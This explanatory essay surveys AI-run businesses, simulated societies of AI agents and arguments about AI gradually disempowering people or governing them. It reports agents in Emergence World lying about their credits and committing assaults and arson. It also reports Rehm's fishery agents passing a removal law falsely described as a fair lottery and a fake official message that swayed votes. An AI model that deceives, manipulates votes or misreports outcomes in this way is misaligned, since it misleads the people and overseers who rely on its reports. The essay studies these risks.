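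Most of what is known about Luna and Mona comes from Andon Labs, which has an interest in publicity. Barmann calls the shop a stunt, and *Andon Labs*, a page on the site of Y Combinator, one of the company's backers, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Stories like the one about the exploding eggs bring the company publicity as well as useful data. The company also chose which logs about the dismissal to publish, though a colleague of the dismissed employee confirmed to Pirate Wires that it had happened.

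By the summer, the lab had also already replaced Sonnet 4.6 with newer models, and it plans to keep upgrading. The candle orders of April are therefore weak evidence of what an agent could do a year later. The employees' legal position is slower to change, because it depends on who signs the contracts.

Other companies may sign different contracts. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs announced in September that it was opening its platform to others. The lab guarantees its employees' pay and reviews dismissals because it is running an experiment and expects reporters to ask how it treats them. A chain of shops that adopts an AI manager to save money would have less reason to do either.

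## Simulated societies governed by AI agents

Andon Labs gave each of its agents a business to run and kept the power to overrule it. In two other experiments from 2026, groups of AI agents made rules for one another and were affected by the results, one group in a simulated town and the other beside a simulated lake. These experiments give some idea of whether AI agents can keep a small society going and how they treat its members when there isn't enough for everyone. They can't show what AI rule would be like for people, because no people lived in either simulation.

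### A town with a constitution

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town built by the startup Emergence AI. The town has more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station, and follows New York's time and weather. Its ten residents are AI agents, each with a name, a memory and a role, such as explorer or resource strategist. They can read real news and search the internet, and they act by choosing from more than 120 tools, some of which work only in certain places.

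The agents' energy falls constantly, they die if it reaches zero, and recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits. Every few days the agents present their recent achievements and vote on who deserves more credits. They can also give credits to each other or steal them.

The town starts with a constitution of five articles:

1. Agents may amend the constitution.
2. They must vote and use their own judgement, and silence is a breach of civic duty.
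3. Equality depends on measurable contribution, and an agent that achieves nothing loses its say over the town's resources.
4. Agents may change their names and identities but remain responsible for what they did before.
5. Agents earn credits by contributing to the town.

Any agent at the town hall can propose adding a rule, a tool or a resident, or removing a resident. A proposal passes if 70% of the agents support it. The proposer counts towards that total, so in a town of ten, six others must agree. An administrator, another AI agent that the residents can't see, then carries out the decision.

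The criminal law is much weaker. The agents' instructions describe violence, theft and arson as crimes, but the software lets agents commit them. Victims can file a complaint at the police station, and the town can vote for sanctions.

### How five towns fared

Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town for 15 days each. In four of them, all ten agents used the same model, with a different model in each town: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The agents in the fifth town used a mixture of all four models.

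The paper shows most of the crime totals only as a graph, so those totals in the table, and the proposal figures for the Grok and mixed towns, come from IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* (2026). IBTimes UK gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | Articles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
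| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | 55–85% of votes in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237 or 352 | 59 proposals, 37% rejected | 15 |
| Grok | 0 of 10 | 183 | 10 proposals, 80% approved | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | No votes | 0 |

Grok's town lasted four days. Early on the first day, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, which hit back at once. About an hour later, a third agent, Flora, accused Anchor of evading tax and stole its credits. Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu* lists the town's crimes as 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arsons.

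But crime is a poor guide to which towns survived. Gemini's agents all survived, despite committing nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost none, but they neglected their own needs and died within a week. An overseer who watched only the crime figures would have worried about Gemini's town and missed that GPT-5-mini's agents were dying.

Claude's town looks like the best advertisement for machine government. Its agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Akkil and colleagues are wary of the 98% approval rate, because they treat anything above 85% as a sign that voters are approving proposals as a formality. The voting rules may explain some of it. A proposal passed automatically once six other agents had backed it, and the average proposal received

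332 ÷ 58 ≈ 5.7 votes,

so agents who disagreed may often have arrived after the result was settled.

Claude's town also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 messages, an agent told others it had no credits and would shut down without help, when the town's records showed it still had some. The lying was less widespread than that number suggests, because one lie sent to five agents counts as five, and all the suspect messages in that town came from about six episodes. Still, people would find it hard to hold a government to account if it lied about its budget, even if it never broke the criminal law.

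### Agents in mixed company

Kade, an agent that ran on Claude, committed no crimes in 1,826 actions when all its neighbours also ran on Claude. In the mixed town, it lived near Flora, which ran on Gemini there and set fire to dozens of buildings. Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions were threatening Flora and stealing from it twice, after Flora had burned Kade's home twice.

Grok's agents changed in the other direction. Crimes made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on the agents around it, so testing a model alone isn't enough to show that it is safe. This is plausible, but the comparison is rough because the mixed town had only three Grok agents, filling three of the ten roles, and the figures come from one run.

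The agents in the mixed town also lost track of whether their decisions had been carried out. They voted to create a new resident called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. The survivors prepared a welcome protocol and published a letter to Lux, who never appeared. A ministry that relied on its own agents' reports could likewise believe it had built a hospital that didn't exist.

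The designers contributed heavily to this behavior through their instructions. They told the agents that influence could come from getting proposals accepted, writing good blog posts, or asserting dominance through physical acts such as punching, although they called violence criminal in the same passage. They also told the "conflict mediator" to manufacture conflict and the "intel specialist" to "take what you can". Every town had these instructions, so they can't explain why the towns differed, but they make the amount of crime a bad estimate of how agents would behave in an ordinary office.

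Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and say the broad outcomes were consistent, but they report one run of each and don't claim to rank the models. They also used cheaper models rather than each company's best. Emergence's chief executive, Satya Nitta, said the results weren't a direct forecast of the real world, according to Avaz.

### A fishery with laws written as code

In the second experiment, software carries out the laws, whereas agents in the town can ignore their constitution. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave five agents a shared lake for up to 12 rounds. In each round they catch fish, and the fish left in the lake then double, up to the lake's capacity. If a full lake holds 100 tons, the agents can take 50 every round, because the other 50 will grow back to 100. Each agent needs seven tons a round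 and has to use its savings if it catches less. If its savings run out, it starves and leaves the game for good.

After fishing, the agents talk and may propose laws, which they write as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, tax savings, spend money from a common treasury or remove a member. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and rejects it if it breaks the basic rules, for example by creating money from nothing. The agent that wrote it then gets up to two chances to repair it. Voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, and a majority decides. If the law passes, the software runs it every round until the agents repeal it.

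Rehm compared three levels of scarcity. Five agents need 35 tons a round between them. In the easiest game the lake can supply 50. In the middle one its capacity falls to 65 tons, which yields 32.5 a round, so the agents must save some of the early surplus. In the hardest it falls to 56 tons, which yields

56 ÷ 2 = 28 = 4 × 7,

or enough for four agents. All five can then survive only by drawing on fish they have already saved.

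Rehm tested eight models and played 40 games under each set of conditions. He counted a game as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. When fish were plentiful, the success rate was 75% with lawmaking and 52.5% without it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. At the middle difficulty, 5% of games succeeded with or without lawmaking. At the hardest, the rate was 2.5% (one game in 40) with lawmaking and zero without it.

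That one success is not very comforting. The agents voted three to two for a law that removed four of the five, including its author, and removed agents don't count as starved. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code chose agents by how long they had been in the game. Voters in these games didn't see the code. A human official who approved AI-written rules from a summary could miss a similar discrepancy.

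Letting the agents reason for longer raised the success rate in the hardest game to 27.5%, as did starting them with 100 units in the treasury. All eleven successes with longer reasoning involved removing members, but ten of the eleven with starting funds kept all five agents. Giving one agent the power to enact laws without a vote led to a 15% success rate, which was not significantly better than under majority rule.

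### Voting to remove a member

Agents often proposed removing an agent but rarely agreed to it. Across all three levels of scarcity, laws that would immediately remove a named agent made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of these passed. Laws that would remove an agent at a later date passed more often.

To find out why, Rehm took a law from one of the games and put different versions of it to a vote. One version removed an agent immediately, and the ballot named that agent. Another would remove agents who couldn't support themselves if the stock of fish later fell to ten tons, and the ballot named nobody. Voters approved the immediate removal 8.3% of the time and the deferred one 54.7% of the time.

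Two-thirds of those voting on the deferred version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they weren't simply failing to notice it. When Rehm showed voters the full code instead of a summary, approval fell to 4.2% and 35.4%, but the gap remained.

The two versions differ in both timing and naming, so Rehm ran a further test to separate them. It gave these approval rates:

| | Victim named | Victim not named |
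|---|---|---|
| Removal at once | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Removal deferred | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Delay made more difference than anonymity. This could be rational, since a deferred removal may never happen. In the games, agents enacted 66 deferred laws, and only 24 were followed by a removal. But when the threshold is reached, the software removes the victim without another vote, even if nobody would have approved the removal that day.

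The trial run before the vote has a similar weakness, because it tests a law only against present conditions. In one game, agents enacted a law that topped up poor members' accounts without taking the money from anywhere. The law passed the trial run because nobody was poor at the time. Whenever somebody later became poor, the software cancelled the payment.

### What a short note changed

In a separate test, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would immediately remove one named agent, and sometimes added a note to their instructions. In the hardest conditions, agents without a note approved their own removal 34% of the time. The rate was 91% with a note about duty to the community and 2.5% with a note about self-interest.

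Each note is a short paragraph, though Rehm calls this the effect of a single sentence. The note about duty also praises the willingness to remove others and promises that the community's survival will be the reward for sacrifice, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do.

Other notes affected how agents voted on removing somebody else. Approval fell by 10 percentage points when agents were told that the victim would not survive for long, and by 28 when they were told that removal required a documented offence, public evidence and a prior warning. The law met none of those requirements, so the agents may just have been applying the rules they had. That would be useful in an institution if its rules were good.

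Voters reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots, whichever note they received. An overseer who asked these agents whether they saw a moral problem would therefore learn very little about how they would vote.

False information could be as powerful as a note. In an exploratory test on one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Rehm searched for a message that would make it approve a removal even though there were plenty of fish. The most effective was a fake official correction claiming that fish were scarce and that the victim had agreed to go. It raised approval from 3 of 40 ballots to 37.

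### From simulated agents to real people

If a few sentences can change a vote this much, whoever writes an institution's instructions may have more power than the agents who vote. Suppose a housing authority let a panel of agents decide whom to evict. Someone who added a paragraph to the agents' instructions about the duty to free up homes might change hundreds of decisions without changing the law. The tenants would be under that person's power unless they could discover the paragraph and challenge it.

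Agents may also coordinate without authorisation, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did during a real evaluation in July 2026.

Akkil and colleagues argue that people can't review every action without losing the speed that makes agents useful. They would rather have software block forbidden actions, and watch for early signs of trouble, because their towns diverged within the first week. But a weekly review would have come three days too late for Grok's town. Lies and unfair laws are also harder for software to block than punches.

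Neither experiment compares agents with human groups under the same conditions, so neither shows that agents govern worse than people. Adding simulated citizens wouldn't establish how real ones would react. In *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), language models played 10,000 people in a bar-room confrontation. For a developed country with a real assault rate of 0.26%, one model produced a rate of 0.25% and another produced 12%.

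The fishery's voters also had a protection that people might lack, because they could lose their own places and so had a reason to read the ballot carefully. Naming the victim of a deferred removal cut approval by 39 percentage points when the victim was the voter, but by only about 5 when it was another agent. If machines held all the votes and only people could be removed, no voter would have that reason to read carefully. The machines might care more about people than these agents cared about each other, but a game without people can't test that.

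## AGI that gradually replaces people in the economy, the state and culture

A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and a company needs workers and customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this need is a large part of the reason institutions serve people, and that it will disappear if machines replace human labour and thought. Their scenario is a form of drift in which every AI system can go on following its owner's instructions. They make six claims:

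1. Large social systems such as economies and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems aligned with their wishes partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
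4. Some systems already reward things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift away from what people want, people could become disempowered and, in the extreme case, unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Suppose a mining company in a remote town pays for a clinic because sick miners can't dig. It will probably keep the clinic open even if no miner asks it to. If machines dig the ore, the company loses that reason to fund the clinic, and the townspeople can no longer threaten to strike.

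But being needed is a weaker protection than this example suggests. Plantation owners needed slaves and still treated them atrociously. Many countries also look after pensioners whose labour nobody needs. People seem to be safest when they can refuse to cooperate, or when they matter to others who can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have done terrible things while relying on human labour, but they argue that this reliance still left people some influence, and that systems which failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

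Gradual replacement does not require superintelligence. Machines only have to do the work about as well as people and more cheaply, so AGI would be enough for most office jobs. But AGI covers only cognitive work, so nurses, plumbers and builders would keep some bargaining power until robots could replace them too.

### Work and spending

Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and pay for labour has made up about 60% of its output for over a century. People therefore do much of the economy's work and choose most of what it produces. Someone can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money to spend because she works too.

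Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator does the sums, but a person has to decide which sums to do. AGI could do both, which would leave fewer tasks for people to move to. Rising wages wouldn't prove that workers were safe, because wages can rise before they collapse. This happens in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, where wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them.

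Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever, through shares or government payments, but they command a shrinking part of the economy and make fewer of its decisions. Output could grow rapidly while more and more of it went into computing that served no human purpose. In the absolute kind, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. A family whose income rises by 10% can end up worse off if demand from data centres raises its rent and electricity bills by half.

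Relative disempowerment requires only that the AI-run part of the economy grow faster than the human part. Absolute disempowerment also requires that AI-run firms seek land and energy for something other than selling goods to people, and that governments let them outbid families for both.

### Why competitors hand over decisions

Competition may push firms to give AI more authority than their managers would like. Suppose, with invented figures, that two haulage companies each take in $100 million a year and make a profit of $5 million. Both let AI set routes and prices, but one spends $3 million on people who review the AI's decisions, so its profit falls to $2 million. If the other company then cuts its prices by 3% and the careful one matches it, the careless company still makes

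5 − 3 = $2 million,

while the careful one makes

2 − 3 = −$1 million

and can't go on like that for long. Its managers may understand perfectly well why reviewers matter. A law that made both companies employ reviewers would remove the handicap, though a foreign rival might escape it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a possible path in which AI systems start by writing emails and doing administrative work, and later run departments and supply chains. Once they set the pace of business, other firms need more AI to keep up. People lose the skills to take over again and, as in Kaczynski's version, depend on the systems too much to switch them off. Governments can't remove AI from their armies either, because a rival that kept it would be stronger. Each decision to use more AI seems sensible when somebody makes it, because it saves time or money.

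In their account, competition is a cause of the first three steps of the argument for domination. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same pressure inside public institutions, which come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck compared with a fast algorithm and remove it.

Competition has this effect only if firms do better with less oversight. The AI-run shop and café lose money, and Klarna had to start hiring people again after its service suffered. Firms at present sometimes do worse when they hand over too much to AI, but this would happen less as AI made fewer mistakes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled well short of AGI, firms might still benefit from employing the reviewers.

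The pressure also varies between institutions. A tax office has no competitor that can take its customers, but states compete with each other economically and militarily, and Kulveit and colleagues expect this to push governments the same way. A government can also put pressure on itself, as the UAE has done with its two-year deadline.

### Taxes, soldiers and judges

Kulveit and colleagues look at three things a state gets from its people: money, security forces, and judgement in making and applying the law. As a hypothetical example of how the money could change, suppose the economy produces 100, workers receive 60% of it, and the government taxes all income at 30%. Machines then raise output to 300, but workers' share falls to 10%.

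| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 30 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Revenue from workers | 18 | 9 |

Workers used to supply 60% of the government's revenue and now supply 10%. If they all stopped paying taxes in protest, the government would once have lost most of its revenue. Now it would keep 81 out of 90, which is far more than its total revenue before the change. It would also have less financial reason to fund schools, because most of its revenue would no longer depend on people's skills.

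Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so can take less notice of their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was already one when it found the oil. A new source of revenue seems to be more dangerous where institutions are weak.

Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a mutiny. Automated forces might not refuse orders or mutiny, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began. People in courts and ministries might come to need AI to explain the law to them, because AI had drafted so much of it.

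In a state where AGI has replaced people, crime, corruption and waiting times might all fall while citizens lost their influence, so the usual statistics wouldn't show this relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, the state treats people as a nuisance to manage and denies them basic freedoms.

Either would remove checks on power that help prevent domination. But the rulers, not the machines, would dominate everyone else, unless the rulers couldn't overrule the machines either, perhaps because they no longer understood the advice they were following.

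### Stories, friends and beliefs

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art. They compare ideas to organisms that spread from one human host to another. An idea can harm its hosts and still spread, but it dies out without them. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect whose members are celibate, have almost died out. A doctrine that AI systems wrote, taught and acted on could survive no matter how much it harmed people.

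One early example of a cultural pattern spreading between AI models is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. Other companies' models can now take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

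AI can also take over more personal roles. It offers patience and affection that people often can't get from each other, and some people already describe chatbots as close friends. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that competition might spread AI's influence. If people who use AI produce work that reflects values other than their own, but outcompete people who work without it, more and more of a society's important work will reflect values that people don't share.

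Kulveit and colleagues offer Indigenous cultures in North America as an example of relative disempowerment. Some of these cultures now produce more elaborate art and reach a wider audience than before, yet have little influence within the states around them. Human culture could flourish in the same way beside a much larger AI-made culture. In absolute disempowerment, people no longer understand the culture around them, or it actively uses them, for instance as recruits in ideological battles they can't follow.

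Culture is the hardest part of the argument to test, partly because nobody can measure people's share of it the way economists measure labour's share of output. It is also hard to say when culture has turned against human wishes, because culture shapes those wishes, as Kulveit and colleagues admit. A Victorian, for example, might have thought that modern culture had already turned against human wishes.

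### How one failure causes another

The state can regulate firms and public opinion can restrain the state, but firms can also use their money to influence both. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence legislation and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbyists and advertising, win weaker rules and use the extra profits to buy more influence.

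Using one system to repair another can also overload the first. If the state protects people from AI propaganda by deciding what anyone may publish, it gains power over what voters know. If people get more direct power over the state, whoever can sway public opinion also gains more power over the state.

The tobacco companies eventually lost many of their battles, because doctors, voters and courts used the same connections against them. The fifth claim therefore shows that trouble can spread, but not that it usually will. Predictions about the sixth vary widely. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, wrote in 2024 that he saw an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AGI in a way that led to human extinction. In its guide *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours calls the problem potentially very important but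 is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread loss of jobs in payroll records from a fixed group of US firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees. The study sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks were to automation by language models. If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, employment should be falling in the jobs it does best. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 4% in the most susceptible group and by about 6% in the sample overall.

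Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who had a job in each category at the start, there were 89 in exposed occupations by the end and 110 in the others. Since

89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81,

employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where AI mostly complements workers, employment is flat or rising. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

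Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they haven't shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says he suspects remote work, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. But the gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work, and it has kept widening.

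Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national survey to study unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. It didn't spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either.

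The two studies can both be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café isn't working in the exposed occupation, but she isn't unemployed either. She may earn less and learn less, but she still pays taxes and can still go on strike. Neither study shows people losing their economic leverage, but neither can rule out that AGI will cause this, because both measure the effects of today's AI.

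The fall in hiring would matter most for oversight. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms and workers will stop investing in skills once they expect machines to take over the work, even if the machines can't do it yet. An accountancy firm that hires no trainees this year saves money, but in fifteen years it will have fewer senior accountants who can tell when an AI has made a mistake. Oversight could therefore weaken while most people still have jobs.

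### Machines that out-argue people

The cultural part of the argument assumes that AI can compete with people at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had cash incentives and time to prepare. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

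In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7p more than a control group, while those who talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more.

The AI's advantage over debaters seems to come from writing more, and faster. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

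Most of the effect on opinions faded within five to ten months, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could reach again. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes in a political conversation, and most voters wouldn't talk politics with a stranger for that long. Somebody who talks to the same chatbot every day might be easier to influence, but these experiments don't test that.

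So AI can already do one important cultural job, persuasion, better than skilled people, at least in writing. But people chose the causes it argued for. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that power could shift to rich organisations that use such systems, or to the companies that supply them and decide which positions they will defend. They also think cheap persuasion might help small charities and grassroots campaigners. All of these outcomes would redistribute power among people. AI systems would steer culture for themselves only if they also chose the causes.

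### Whether aligning each AI system would be enough

Suppose everyone had an AGI assistant that served them faithfully. It could read every bill before parliament, warn a user that a change to the pension rules would cost her money, find 100,000 people in the same position and help them draft an amendment. Lobbyists do this now for clients who can pay. People often lose influence because they don't notice what is happening or can't organise, and good assistants would help with both. 80,000 Hours says the problem may not be pressing, partly because advanced AI might help people navigate it.

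Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough, because each can do what its user asks while society as a whole moves away from what people want. The owner of the careful haulage company and her competitor each have a loyal assistant. She already knows that oversight is valuable. Her assistant can tell her that everyone would be better off if all the companies kept their reviewers, but it must also tell her that she will lose money if she is the only one who does.

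*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows a simple version of this in simulated grid worlds, where an AI assistant helped one person while a bystander shared the space. The bystander lost power in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on how the researchers set up the assistant. The simulations show that an assistant can harm other people without disobeying its user, though small artificial grids can't show how often this would happen in a real economy.

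Still, the haulage companies could use their assistants to negotiate a rule that bound them all, and to check that nobody was cheating. Many agreements fail today because negotiation is slow and cheating is hard to detect. Assistants would help most if people had good ones while they could still strike, vote and withhold taxes, and much less if the best ones belonged to companies that profited from the handover. Aligning each AI system would make a solution easier to reach, but people would still have to agree on one and enforce it.

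### Whether voters could tax the machines

Money wouldn't be the obstacle to redistribution. In the tax illustration, workers take home 42 after tax at first and only 21 after the machines arrive. The government could pay them 42 out of its 90. They would then have

21 + 42 = 63,

or half as much again as they started with, and the government would still have 48 left, compared with 30 before. Nor does the right to vote depend on paying tax. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on public money, and politicians are very careful not to upset them.

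But two-thirds of the workers' income would now come from the government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution solves the economic problem by moving the burden to the state, just as the state has less reason to listen to its citizens. Workers would no longer be able to withhold money from the government, which could instead withhold money from them. If it could do so at will, it would dominate them in Pettit's sense. Robodebt's victims found it hard to argue with a government that controlled both the payments and the calculations. Workers' share of total output would also have fallen from 42% to 21%, even though they would have gained in absolute terms.

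How serious this is depends on whether anything stops the government from cutting the payments. Fair elections and independent courts would be a real check, especially if the law made the payments a right or if people owned a share of the machines. A democracy that set up these protections early might avoid the worst of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but people in a country without free elections can't vote for them.

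### Whether owners would stay in charge

Machines have owners, who can give them orders, replace them or sell them. If shareholders own a fully automated company, they seem to be in power. Many ordinary people own shares through their pension funds.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership isn't enough to keep power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats were very powerful when the industrial revolution began, but lost power to entrepreneurs because the new wealth came from factories. Owners who insisted on making their own decisions rather than deferring to AI might fall behind in the same way. 80,000 Hours imagines a company board that still has the legal authority to overrule its AI, but sees the share price plummet when it tries to because the AI had the better strategy.

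The comparison with the aristocracy is weaker than it looks, because the aristocrats lost out to other people, who owned the factories, whereas an AI system would first have to acquire property or control somebody else's in practice. A board that gives up some profit to get what it wants is also still in charge. It would lose control only if it no longer understood its choices, or if a few bad ones would put the company out of business.

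Owners might therefore stay in charge for a long time, particularly those with enough money to survive a mistake. That wouldn't help people who own very little, because they would have lost the bargaining power their labour gave them and would live under the power of the machines' owners.

### Which remedies address which causes

Kulveit and colleagues propose many remedies and are frank about their limits. The table matches the main ones with the problems they address.

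| Problem | Proposed remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Competition to delegate | Laws that require human oversight or restrict what AI may decide or own | Firms profit from evading them, and rivals abroad may have no such laws |
| Loss of wages | Progressive taxes on AI revenue, to pay people and subsidise human work | People depend more on the state |
| A state that needs people less | Faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that argue for people | Whoever sways opinion gains more power |
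| Laws and institutions too complex to follow | Rules that AI's output must be understandable to people | Simpler output may be less useful |
| AI influence on culture | Monitoring of AI's effects on users, and social norms that support human agency | The same AI may change the norms |
| Trouble that spreads between systems | Early warning signs, and research on aligning whole societies of people and machines | Nobody yet knows how to do it |

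Measurement would support all of these. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much it spends without supervision. The last two would help reveal a handover that employment figures can miss, since a company might keep all its staff but leave the decisions to AI.

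Limits on AI's influence would probably be stopgaps. The more money a limit costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind countries that don't. But skills are much easier to keep than to recover, so a stopgap could be worth having because it might preserve people's skills and bargaining power during the years it takes to negotiate something better.

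Their list includes no remedy specifically for automated police and armies, although restrictions on what AI may decide could cover them. A country could require every armed unit to include people with the right to refuse an order. This would preserve one of the oldest checks on governments, but the country's generals would object that a neighbouring country's machines could react faster.

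## A friendly superintelligence that governs

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told *Life* magazine in 1970 that once computers got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." The philosopher Sparrow (2023) begins *Friendly AI will still be our master* with this remark and argues that even the lucky outcome would be slavery. In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Luck (2024) quotes a more favorable view from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who said in 2015 that people want to be the family pet and be looked after all the time.

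Suppose an ASI runs a country's courts, hospitals and power stations. Nobody goes hungry, and the hospitals have no waiting lists. The ASI has never punished anyone for criticising it, and it even makes sure that a citizen's newspaper campaigning to have it switched off arrives on time. If the citizens still have a complaint, it must be about the ASI's power over them, because the ASI isn't harming them.

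### Pettit's theory of domination

According to Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*, which Sparrow quotes, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference covers more than force. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says it includes removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. The ASI could interfere with the publisher by closing her newspaper, fining her readers, or convincing her that nobody reads it. Since deception counts as interference, even an ASI with no police or money of its own could dominate people if it could mislead them whenever it liked.

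The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought of a free choice as one in which all the doors are open. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) adds that there must also be no doorkeeper who could close them at will. By Pettit's standard, the publisher's choice is not free, because the ASI could close any of the doors at will, even though all of them are open now.

Pettit uses "arbitrary" to mean roughly "unchecked", not unfair or capricious. A perfectly wise judge therefore has arbitrary power if nobody can make her follow the law. In 1997 he explained that an act of interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. Power stops being arbitrary when people can effectively contest decisions that don't answer to their interests or ideas.

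The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and changing jobs. An ASI that controlled only trivial matters, such as the colour of buses, wouldn't dominate anyone in a worrying way.

Under Pettit's eyeball test, people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. Sparrow treats the test partly as a guide to whether people feel dominated, but for Pettit it depends on whether they have good reason to be afraid. A timid person passes if their rights are secure, and a slave fails even if defiant. The publisher's subscribers would also fail, even if they adored the ASI and had never feared it.

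A dominating power must also be an agent, so the weather cannot dominate anyone. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argued in 2022 that government by algorithm could reduce domination, partly because algorithms have no will of their own and partly because they leave officials less discretion. Hamilton (2025) notes in *Digital Domination* that Sparks and Jayaram attach conditions to this claim. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, for example, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, or the algorithm may just carry out its creators' will.

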